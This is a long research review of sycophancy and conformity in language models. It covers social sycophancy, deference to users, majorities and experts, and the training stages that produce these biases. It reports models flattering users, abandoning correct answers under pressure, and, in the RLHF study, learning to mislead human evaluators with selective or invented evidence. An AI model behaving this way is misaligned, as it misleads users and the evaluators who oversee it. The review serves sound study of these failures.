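In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader kind of agreement they call social sycophancy, which includes validating users emotionally, being indirect instead of giving clear advice, and accepting users' framing of a problem. They pooled preferences about advice from three datasets, one of which, UltraFeedback, records GPT-4's judgements instead of people's. In this pool, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user emotionally, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely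 used collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, 47% of the preferred answers were indirect, compared with 41% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers did not accept the user's framing significantly more often in either case.

These differences are small, but training can make them larger. If the two answers in a pair validate the user independently, 38% against 33% means that a validating answer beats a non-validating one about 55% of the time, a reward gap of about 0.22. At β = 4, training on this gap would raise the rate of validation from 30% to 51%. This calculation is rough because validating answers may also have been better in other ways.

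Researchers can avoid that problem by choosing which people see an agreeable answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute that members of an online forum had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

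Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments that compared AI replies directly, they also trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. After the live chat, people whose chatbot had endorsed them felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

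In approval training, the answers that left people more convinced of a doubtful position would therefore get higher ratings. Participants often described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair", so they apparently didn't see themselves as rewarding flattery. Telling them that a reply came from a person instead of an AI raised their ratings but made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed their judgement.

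The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. People may prefer endorsement to a tactful "it depends" much less strongly than they prefer it to disapproval. Each participant rated only one kind of reply, so the ratings don't translate directly into the win rates that a reward model learns from. Participants were also judging advice about themselves, or imagining that they were, which gave them more reason to enjoy flattery than a paid rater has when comparing two answers to a stranger's question.

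### Affirming both sides of a dispute

*ELEPHANT* also includes a test that distinguishes sycophancy from a settled opinion. The researchers took 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had sided with the writer in every post. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and eleven models judged both versions, answering only whether the narrator was in the wrong.

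On average, the models cleared both parties in 48% of the conflicts. A model that followed the majority of Reddit readers, or any other fixed moral view that blames one party, would have cleared only one. The rates varied widely:

| Model | Cleared both sides |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% |

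Leniency may account for part of the 48%. A model that answered "not in the wrong" at random 70% of the time, regardless of the story, would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts. Some verdicts might also reflect a judgment that neither party did anything terrible, which the required one-word answer couldn't express.

*ELEPHANT* raises a similar doubt with stories rewritten in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the dispute. GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of conflicts, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 68%, against 67% before. If these verdicts had mainly reflected a tendency to please the user, the rate should have dropped much further. The models may instead have accepted whichever account they were given. But emotional validation of both sides, measured in longer answers, fell from 69% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 4% for the Llama model.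 The user's involvement therefore seems to affect comforting language much more than it affects the verdict.

The eleven models were tested from March to September 2025, so none is current. Later work suggests that the rates depend on how a model works and how people access it. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week student project from January 2026, Alexis Wang found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) applied the *ELEPHANT* measures through both the chat interfaces most people use and the programming interfaces researchers usually test. The results differed, so a rate measured through a programming interface may not describe what ordinary users see.

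A low score on one kind of sycophancy doesn't guarantee a low score on another. In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-4o was among the more sycophantic models and Gemini was the least. An earlier study that measured agreement with factual errors had found the reverse. A developer could train a model to correct users' factual errors and still have it tell every user that the other person was at fault in their quarrel.

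### Convincing answers that are still wrong

A wrong answer can win approval by being persuasive, as well as by agreeing with the user. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge the results under time limits. Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but made the answers barely more likely to be correct.

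After the model was trained, the evaluators accepted wrong answers to the passage questions about 24 percentage points more often. Some of its answers defended a wrong choice with selective or invented evidence, and some of its programs failed in ways that the evaluators' simple tests didn't catch.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* adds little to the case that approval training makes models more persuasive without making them more accurate, because its experiments have serious problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post in the ICLR conference's blog track, reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. A rerun of one experiment with the bugs fixed found no evidence for the original claims. The post doesn't dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.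 In the programming task, the original researchers also used a stand-in for human judgement, rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

### When deferring to the user is reasonable

A user's opinion may be evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing it isn't necessarily flattering the user. Suppose a model is 70% sure of "Harrisburg" and a user who is right 60% of the time on such questions says "Philadelphia". By Bayes' rule, the odds on Harrisburg fall from 2.33 to 1.56, so the model should now be 61% sure. It should still answer "Harrisburg" but sound less certain. It should switch to "Philadelphia" only if the user is right more than 70% of the time.

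Standard tests count how often a model switches, so they can mistake this kind of updating for sycophancy. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *BASIL*. They asked models how likely an outcome was, such as a negotiation ending a certain way or an action being morally acceptable, in three versions of the same prompt. One contained no opinion, another said that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and the third said "I believe" it would. If models treated opinions only as evidence, the user's belief should have moved their estimates about as much as the named person's, since the prompt gave no reason to think that either knew more.

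It moved them further in every model in the main comparison, though by very different amounts. The figures below are changes in log-odds when the researchers asked for each probability once:

| Model | Effect of a named person's belief | Extra effect when the belief is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
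| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

For GPT-4o mini, the extra effect of an opinion being the user's would move an estimate of 50% to about 52%. Four fifths of the total shift appeared when the opinion was somebody else's, so most of what would count as sycophancy in a simple switching test of this model is a response to opinions in general. The smallest Llama model hardly reacted to the named person's opinion, but the user's belief would move its estimate from 50% to 76%, which is hard to justify as weighing evidence. The comparison may understate sycophancy, because a model could take the mention of another person's opinion as a hint about the user's own.

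Atwell and colleagues also checked whether the user's opinion made the models' reasoning less consistent. They asked each model how likely the outcome was before it saw a piece of evidence, and how likely that evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. Bayes' rule uses these estimates to calculate the probability the model should give after seeing the evidence. If that probability is 67%, a model that gives 75% has overreacted to the evidence, and a user's encouragement that raises its estimate to 85% makes the error worse. A model that gives 55% has underreacted, and the same encouragement may bring its estimate closer to 67%.

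Error usually grew significantly when models had overreacted, and it shrank when they had underreacted. The researchers describe the improvement as right for the wrong reason, because the user's opinion happened to push the models in the right direction.

This second test is biased towards calling a shift irrational, because its Bayesian answer takes account of the evidence but treats the user's opinion as worthless. If the user has real knowledge of the situation, a model that reasons well should reach a different answer. The comparison with a named person is better evidence of sycophancy, because it allows opinions to carry some information and leaves only the question of why the user's should carry more.

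Approval training doesn't by itself teach a model to tell good corrections from bad ones, because a rater who rewards agreement rewards the model for accepting either kind. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that accepting good corrections and accepting bad ones also rely on partly overlapping model components. A developer who suppresses sycophancy may therefore get a model that keeps "Harrisburg" as the capital of Pennsylvania when a user says "Philadelphia", but also keeps its own mistakes when a user points them out.

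## How models respond to majorities and experts described in a prompt

Models respond to what a prompt says other people think, as well as to what it says the user thinks. Most experiments on this adapt Solomon Asch's line-judging test, giving the group's answers in a sentence or list in the prompt instead of having actors say them. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, for example, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions and added that nine experts had all answered "no". Researchers ask each question with and without the added answers, then count how often the model's answer moves towards the added ones.

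Replacing people with text changes what the experiment can show. In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated two reasons for going along with a group: informational influence, where a person treats the others' answers as evidence, and normative influence, where the person wants to be accepted or to avoid conflict. Someone who hears nine people name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania may decide that the group is probably right, or may still believe it is Harrisburg but not say so. Researchers usually attribute Asch's results to social pressure because his lines were so easy to judge. A model has no standing in the group to lose, so for a model "normative influence" can only mean responding to words that describe social stakes.

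A model has a conformist bias if it is more likely to follow a majority than the majority's share of the group would predict. This is different from simply being influenced by a majority or an expert. To measure it, an experimenter has to vary the size of the majority.

### The majority-force curve

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, did this with groups of copies of the same model. Each copy started with one of two meaningless opinions, chosen at random. The researchers then repeatedly picked one copy, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked which it supported. They first released this work in 2024, and it covers models of that period. A follow-up, by De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used real opinions and added a term for the model's own leaning:

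P(m) = (tanh[b(m + h)] + 1) / 2

P is the probability that the model supports opinion A. The balance of opinion, m, is A's share minus B's share, so it runs from −1 when everyone else supports B to 1 when everyone else supports A. The leaning, h, is positive if the model favours A, and has the same effect as adding h to m. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and the majority force, b, sets how steep the curve is.

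To compare b with the slope at an even split, write A's share as p. Then m = 2p − 1, and differentiating gives

dP/dp = b × (1 − tanh²[b(m + h)])

For a model with no leaning, the tanh term is zero at an even split, so s = b. A majority force above 1 therefore makes the model conformist in the strict sense near an even split. The table gives the chance that such a model follows majorities of three sizes.

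| Majority in the prompt | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 65% | 77% | 92% |
| 100% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

If the model leans toward one option, the slope s at an even split is smaller than b. With b = 2 and a leaning of h = 0.5, s is only 0.84, because the model already picks its favourite most of the time and a change in the split affects its choice less. Its response is steepest when 75% of the others disagree with it. A high fitted b therefore indicates conformity near an even split only if the leaning is weak.

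In the earlier study, the most capable of ten models had the steepest curves in groups of 50, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went slightly against small majorities. A group agrees completely within a reasonable time only if b exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is roughly 2 for 50 copies and 3.5 for 1,000. With 50 copies, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models b fell as the group grew, so Llama 3 70B stopped agreeing reliably at about 30 copies and GPT-4o at about 80.

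These opinions were labels without meaning, so a model had no better reason to choose one than that others had chosen it. Following the majority couldn't make it give a false answer or abandon a view of its own.

### Populations that stay stuck

The 2026 study removes part of that limitation. It covers nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "renewable energy" versus "fossil fuels" to "pizza" versus "pasta", and the curve fitted almost all of them well. The researchers varied the balance so that each opinion was sometimes the majority view, which is necessary for a fair test of conformist bias.

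A population of copies of a model can get stuck on one opinion even though every copy leans towards the other. Suppose b = 2, h = 0.2 and the copies lean towards opinion A. If the group is evenly split, each copy picks A 69% of the time, and the group soon settles on A. But if 90% of the group starts with B, each copy picks A only 8% of the time, and the group settles at about 94% for B.

For this to happen, b must be above 1 and the leaning must be smaller than

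√(1 − 1/b) − artanh(√(1 − 1/b)) / b

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At b = 2 the limit is about 0.27. A model with h = 0.3 would pick A 77% of the time at an even split, and a large group of its copies would return to A from any starting point.

By this calculation, Gemma 3 27B can stay stuck on more than 60% of the pairs, the tested version of Gemini on about 60%, and the tested version of ChatGPT on about 30%. De Marzo and colleagues checked this on 20 pairs for each model by starting groups with 95% of members against their leaning. The formula correctly predicted which pairs would stay stuck and which would recover. In another test, 35 agents that never changed their answer tipped a group of 50 copies of Gemma to the opposite view on how to classify gender. The group kept that view after the researchers removed the 35 agents.

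A stuck population has only settled against its own leaning, though the paper's title describes this as misalignment. Most of the pairs are political positions or matters of taste, with no correct answer. The prompts contained little except other agents' opinions, and no copy saw its own earlier answer, which probably made the copies more likely to follow the others. Five wordings of the prompt all produced S-shaped curves, but the fitted values changed enough to move some pairs in or out of the stuck region.

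Curves measured at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 nearly coincided, so the steepness probably doesn't come from the models' low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its likeliest answer more consistently. Group size mattered less than it did in the older models. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, b held steady or rose slightly while the leaning shrank, so larger groups might get stuck more easily.

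### What other S-shaped curves measure

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had previously answered "yes" or "no" to a question on a topic such as green energy, and that some percentage of its ten peers disagreed. Its chance of switching followed an S-curve, but usually passed 50% only when around 70% or more of the peers disagreed. When 60% disagreed, it therefore switched less often than it would have under proportional copying, whereas conformist bias would have made it switch more often. The St Andrews students who gave extra weight to their own first judgement behaved similarly, although the model's earlier answer had been assigned by the researchers.

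The threshold also depended on the answer the model started with. On questions about values, the model switched from "yes" to "no" when 85% of peers disagreed, and from "no" to "yes" at 63%. On questions about attitudes, it switched from "yes" to "no" at 63% and from "no" to "yes" at 93%. The two directions average 74% for values and 78% for attitudes, so the model resisted changing an assigned answer about equally on both kinds of question. The remaining difference looks like a leaning towards "yes" on values and "no" on attitudes. The wording may explain some of that leaning. One attitude question asked whether the model's feeling towards green energy was positive because of its financial benefits, and a "no" might reject only the reason. GPT-4o mini switched when 40 to 50% of peers disagreed, so it sometimes abandoned an answer that most of them shared.

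In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a model that some of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and found another S-curve. For a plausible forecast, three expert peers were enough to raise the chance of acceptance to 50%, compared with about nine unreliable ones. The remaining peers had not given an opinion, so the curve shows how the model responds to more supporters rather than to a larger majority, and s doesn't apply to it. Instructions about the model's character had an even larger effect. A model told to be credulous accepted the claim after one endorsement, while one told to be highly sceptical never accepted it. Both models in the study were small, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

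### Which answers a majority can move

The best evidence on the strongest recent models comes from an experiment with unanimous groups. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six models ten sentences with a missing word, such as one describing the soup at a roadside café as "surprisingly ___". Each model filled each blank 100 times. The researchers then asked it to choose between two words and two fillers, which fitted the blank but gave the sentence a largely different meaning, and measured how often it chose each option. They repeated the question after listing one, two, five or ten other participants who had all picked whichever of the two words the model chose less often.

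When the model had often written both words itself, one participant choosing the less popular word raised its share by an average of 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. The increase with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the participants instead chose a word the model had never written, the shift was 30 points if the word left the sentence's meaning largely the same, 24 if it kept some of the meaning, and zero if it changed most of it.

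The zero might arise because models judge distant answers more critically, but it could also result from confidence. Suppose ten participants multiply the odds of any answer by nine. An answer the model gives 20% of the time rises to 69%, while one it gives 0.1% of the time rises only to 0.9%. Confidence limits sycophancy in the same way. A reported majority for Philadelphia would be much more likely to mislead a model that already alternates between Philadelphia and Harrisburg than one that never names Philadelphia.

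Going from five participants to ten changed the average shift by less than three points. If a model treated each participant's answer as independent evidence, doubling the number of participants should have shifted its answers much more, unless it had already switched almost completely. Some answers may have reached that ceiling, but a ceiling alone wouldn't explain why GPT-6 Sol shifted less with ten participants than with five.

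Rajasekaran and Vasileiou call shifts towards words the model had already written "informational" and shifts towards words it hadn't written "closer to normative". These labels are hard to defend as a test of motive, since a model may recognise a good word it didn't produce. The experiment also can't establish conformist bias in the strict sense, because the reported participants never disagreed with one another. It does show that current models adjust to a reported consensus, at least when several answers are acceptable.

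### Whose majority it is

The identity of the majority affects how models respond, even when the group label carries no information about accuracy. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models on nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's lines, school science and logic puzzles. The prompts described seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Some prompts assigned the model and the participants to arbitrary groups called Blue and Green, some grouped them as AI systems or humans, and some grouped them by model family.

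Without group labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the majority's wrong one 13.3% of the time. Proportional copying would have produced a rate of 100%, because the majority was unanimous. Conformity averaged 16.7% when the majority belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when it belonged to the other. A majority from the other colour cut conformity to 4.2%, even though being Blue or Green has no bearing on who is right. People show a larger effect in the same direction. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 32% without groups, 58% with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group one.

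Models differed more from people when one participant gave the correct answer. In Asch's work, one such ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. For models, the effect depended on the ally's group:

| Group giving the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

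When an ally from the other group gave the correct answer, the models became more likely to follow their own group's mistake. The ally may have drawn attention to the boundary between the groups, an explanation Soffer and colleagues suggest for a related result. Adding a correct answer to a prompt therefore doesn't reliably keep a model from following a group's mistake.

Asking the models to reason before answering helped more. It cut conformity to an unlabelled majority from 13.3% to 6.7% and left little difference between in-group and out-group majorities. But the experiment only used wrong majorities, so a model that ignored every majority would also do well. Jiaming Qu and colleagues, whom Soffer and colleagues cite, found that reasoning also makes models less likely to accept a correct consensus.

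### Public votes and performance reviews

An experimenter can isolate normative influence by changing the social stakes without changing the evidence. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) asked six models to vote on whether a meeting room should display apples or bananas. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and reported that several colleagues preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret. In another, everyone could see the model's name and vote, which gave the model no extra information about which fruit looked better.

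Four of the six models sided with their colleagues more often when the vote was public. Five did so more often when told the vote would count in their performance review than when told it wouldn't. Making the vote public barely affected GPT-5.1's conformity, but the performance review affected it strongly. Four models also conformed more when told they would keep working with the same colleagues. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, already followed its colleagues every time the vote was public, so the experiment couldn't detect a further increase.

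These results show that descriptions of social stakes can change a model's choice, but not that the model fears a bad review. It may just continue the story as a cautious employee would, and there is little wrong with siding with colleagues in a vote about fruit. The experiment doesn't test whether a performance review would also make a model name the wrong state capital.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of influence inside Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded how the model's internal activity changed when the ballot became public, and how it changed when the colleagues had inspected the room and so knew more than the voter. The two changes pointed in generally opposite directions until about the 25th layer, and became much more similar only in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. The model may therefore process two prompts differently even when they lead to the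 same vote.

### Deference to experts

The colleagues who had inspected the room had a reason to know better. An expert title makes a similar claim without giving the reason, and responding to it is prestige bias. Bajaj and Tiganj attributed the same answers to friends, experts or other language models, and asked four models about 300 questions in each of three areas. When nine sources agreed on a wrong answer, the models followed them this often:

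| Questions | Experts | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgement | 64% | 39% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of the answers that changed moved towards the human, depending on the subject. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% did. Even with an expert present, models kept most of their answers, changing about 7% on the two factual sets and 13% on moral questions.

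The reported answers were right half the time regardless of their source, so an expert's answer was no more reliable than a coin toss. The models could not detect this because they saw only one question at a time. Trusting experts would be sensible in most settings, but the size of the response can indicate whether the trust was excessive. For Llama 3.3 70B on reading comprehension, nine experts who gave a wrong answer shifted the log-odds towards it by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for nine other models and 2.31 for nine friends. If the model treated the nine sources as independent, these shifts correspond to accuracies of 71% for each expert, 60% for each model and 56% for each friend. These percentages are rough because a model's internal odds may not be well calibrated, but 71% is modest for an expert. The more serious weakness is that the model accepted an unsupported statement that nine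 independent experts existed.

The word "expert" seems to matter more than the word "human", although the experiment had no expert language models. Ordinary human friends had no more influence than models did. Soffer and colleagues found that models adopted a unanimous majority's wrong answer 17.4% of the time when the other participants were described as AI and 11.8% when they were described as human. Calling participants "safety-aligned" raised conformity to their wrong answers from 13.3% to 19.6%, and saying they were not safety-aligned lowered it to 6.2%, although safety has little to do with solving a logic puzzle. Similarly, the Fijian villagers took medical advice from someone who was good at growing yams.

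A model's stated trust may not match how it acts. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. When the models had to bet on one, they tended to choose the algorithm. Even on predicting heart disease, the task where algorithms did worst, models bet on the algorithm 52.8% of the time and on the human 34.6%.

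Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the endorser's level of expertise. They gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying which answer a particular person thought was right. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 54% of the time with no endorsement. When a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, and when a board-certified physician did, it fell by 36. When the physician endorsed the correct answer, accuracy rose by 38 points, but when the student did, it fell by 13, as if the student's low standing counted against the answer.

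The general pattern held across subjects, with exceptions. Qwen 2.5 14B got more algebra questions right after a wrong endorsement from anyone, though a professor's helped least. Without endorsements, the models scored between 18% and 36% on algebra, where guessing among five options would score 20%. Mammen and colleagues read the models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters, so the models couldn't reason before answering. This also undermines the conclusion that models built for reasoning are just as susceptible to experts.

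In the same study, the models seemed to represent an expert's writing style and an expert's title partly in the same way. The researchers recorded how the models' internal activity differed between correct answers written in a professor's style and in a schoolchild's style, with no mention of who wrote them. They then subtracted that difference while a model read a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer. The endorsement contained a title but no expert wording, yet the subtraction brought the model's accuracy back towards its level without endorsements. The researchers call their analysis of the layers preliminary.

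Prestige can also come from how other people treat someone. In the fruit vote, Bito and colleagues showed models a record of earlier meetings in which a large majority had sided with one speaker. Four of the six models then followed that speaker more than they followed a stranger. When a newcomer wore the same colour shirt as the influential speaker, three models followed the newcomer more and one less.

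### Whether following users and following majorities are one tendency

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, argue that a single tendency to comply lies behind both sycophancy and conformity to peers. If so, a developer who reduced one might also reduce the other. They measured how often 15 models accepted a wrong answer from one authoritative user and from three agreeing agents. The two rates correlated at about 0.56. Their fitted line predicts that a model that gives in to the user 20% of the time will give in to the agents about 25% of the time.

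A correlation of 0.56 leaves about 69% of the variation in conformity unexplained, and the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 15 models, several of them from the same families. Differences in knowledge, rather than a general tendency to comply, could also produce the correlation. A model that is less sure of its answers will change them more readily under any kind of pressure, which could make both rates rise together. Zhang and Chen chose questions that the models could answer without pressure, but the models may still have differed in how sure they were.

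They also looked in three smaller models for an internal direction shared by user pressure and group pressure. They measured how each model's internal activity shifted from a neutral prompt to one with pressure from a user, and from a neutral prompt to one with pressure from a group. The two shifts pointed in similar directions in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In InternLM3-8B, they lay mainly along different axes, though the angle between them was less than 90 degrees. An angle under 90 degrees is weak evidence of a common mechanism, since two random arrows on a flat plot form one half the time.

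Even a close match could have a simpler cause. Both kinds of pressure put a wrong answer into the prompt and the neutral version doesn't, so the shared movement might represent the suggested answer and not a tendency to please people. A prompt that mentions the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone would help separate these explanations. Bito and colleagues also found opposing directions in the earlier layers of a larger model, which is another reason to doubt that one mechanism covers every kind of compliance.

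Some models also respond differently to the user's opinion than to other people's. Under strong pressure from a group, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the wrong answer more than 60% of the time even when it had been almost certain of the right one, and it clearly responded more to the group than to the user. In the *BASIL* experiments, the smallest Llama model instead followed the user's opinion and ignored a named person's. These results fit a partly shared response to other people's opinions, with separate sensitivities to users and groups, better than they fit a single tendency.

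Zhang and Chen attribute compliance partly to approval training, and Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that such training may teach deference to experts, but neither study varied the training. Models could learn the same habits from ordinary text, because experts and large majorities are often right and people often write as though they are. Finding out whether approval training strengthens those habits, weakens them or has no effect on them requires comparing base models with the tuned models made from them.

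## Which stage of training produces each bias

Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether approval training creates sycophancy or only changes how much of it a model shows. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, recount the early results. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests, on opinions about language-processing research, and found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

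Both results could be right for the models they cover. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so how often it agrees with the user depends on whether the prompt looks more like a friendly exchange or an argument, and on how much of each was in its training text. Developers of several open models have since published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training, so researchers can now test one model on the same questions before and after each stage.

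### Push and firmness

A model may keep its answer under pressure because the pressure barely moved it, or because it was so sure of the answer that even a large movement wasn't enough. Most tests only count changed answers, so they can't tell these cases apart. Yao and colleagues separate them with multiple-choice questions, which they ask once on their own and once after a sentence that names one of the options. Firmness is the model's lead for its own answer over the named one, in log-odds, when nobody has suggested anything. Push is the part of that lead that the suggestion removes:

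push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as its firmness.

Suppose a base model gives "Harrisburg" a probability of 80% and "Philadelphia" 20%, while the tuned version gives them 99% and 1%. Harrisburg's lead, measured in log-odds, is about 1.4 in the base model and 4.6 in the tuned model. If a user's "I think it's Philadelphia" lowers both leads by 2, the base model switches to Philadelphia, with a probability of 65%, while the tuned model still gives Harrisburg 93%. A count of changed answers would make the tuned model look less sycophantic, although the user's opinion moved both models equally far. The tuned model would keep its answer even if the opinion lowered its lead by 4.

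Yao and colleagues measured both quantities in 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Post-training (all training after the base model) multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20. Accuracy on general knowledge changed by only a few points, so the models became much firmer in their answers without knowing much more. Within each checkpoint, the push varied far less from question to question than the lead did, so which answers changed depended mostly on the size of the lead.

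### Prestige bias begins in pretraining

The same experiment attributed suggestions to different people, such as a professor of the subject, a stranger who is nearly always wrong, or the user. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of these suggestions, such as the professor's and the stranger's. In 196 of 200 cases, the base model and the released model trained from it agreed on which suggestion had the larger effect. Models therefore have some prestige bias before anyone rates their answers.

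However, the bias is weak at that stage. Much of a suggestion's effect comes from mentioning an option at all. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, a professor's endorsement added about one point of log-odds to the effect of a mention, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, endorsements by a professor or the user added two to four points, multiplying the odds by between 7 and 55. In the released Llama 3.1 models, they added about as much as in the base versions. Whether post-training strengthens prestige bias therefore depends on the developer's training method.

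Model size also matters. Among Qwen2.5 base models, the user's opinion had more influence than the professor's at 7 billion parameters, but less at 72 billion. This shift towards the expert happened without any post-training.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern inside a model. It compares attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, before and after post-training. Heads that carry a stated opinion already existed in the base model. Among the ten that were strongest after post-training, the average effect had more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116. Picking the ten strongest after training exaggerates the growth, and a line fitted to the whole group has a slope of only 1.33. Post-training seems to have strengthened existing heads rather than created new ones.

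### Giving way when the user objects

The tendency to back down in conversation appears to arise at a different stage of training. Yao and colleagues had a user respond to each model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test this way dropped at most about 20% of their correct answers at nearly every level of firmness. The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

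Fine-tuning on example answers is enough to produce this behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the tendency to give way was strongest in the fine-tuned checkpoint, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage of training.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user said "I think the answer is B" before the question, tuned models switched on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the user said it after the model had answered, they switched on 61% to 100%, and OLMo 2 abandoned every one of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would have kept its firmest answers more often. But a very large push could produce the same result even in a model that weighs evidence, since it would overturn firm and loose answers alike. Firmness did make a difference in Qwen2.5,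 which switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the bias to post-training. They gave base and tuned models seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong labels and an invented earlier answer attributed to the model. None of the cues presented a majority view, so the study didn't test conformity to peers. In four of five model families, the base model switched to the wrong answer less than 4% as many times as the tuned model. In OLMo 2, cues overturned 5.3% of known answers before fine-tuning and 57.7% after it, the largest increase between any two stages.

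A base model holds its answers loosely, so it should switch more often than a tuned model. Yao and colleagues found that it did when a suggestion came before the question, but Gupta and colleagues found the reverse in some of the same model families. Differences in firmness can't reconcile these results. Gupta and colleagues used different prompts, and most of their cues weren't opinions, but the disagreement remains unexplained. Their measurements of internal activity are easier to reconcile with the findings of Yao and colleagues, because a user's suggestion was the only cue that left a clear trace in base models.

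Of the five model families, only Qwen2.5 had a base model that switched more often than its tuned version. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the difference, though they couldn't test it.

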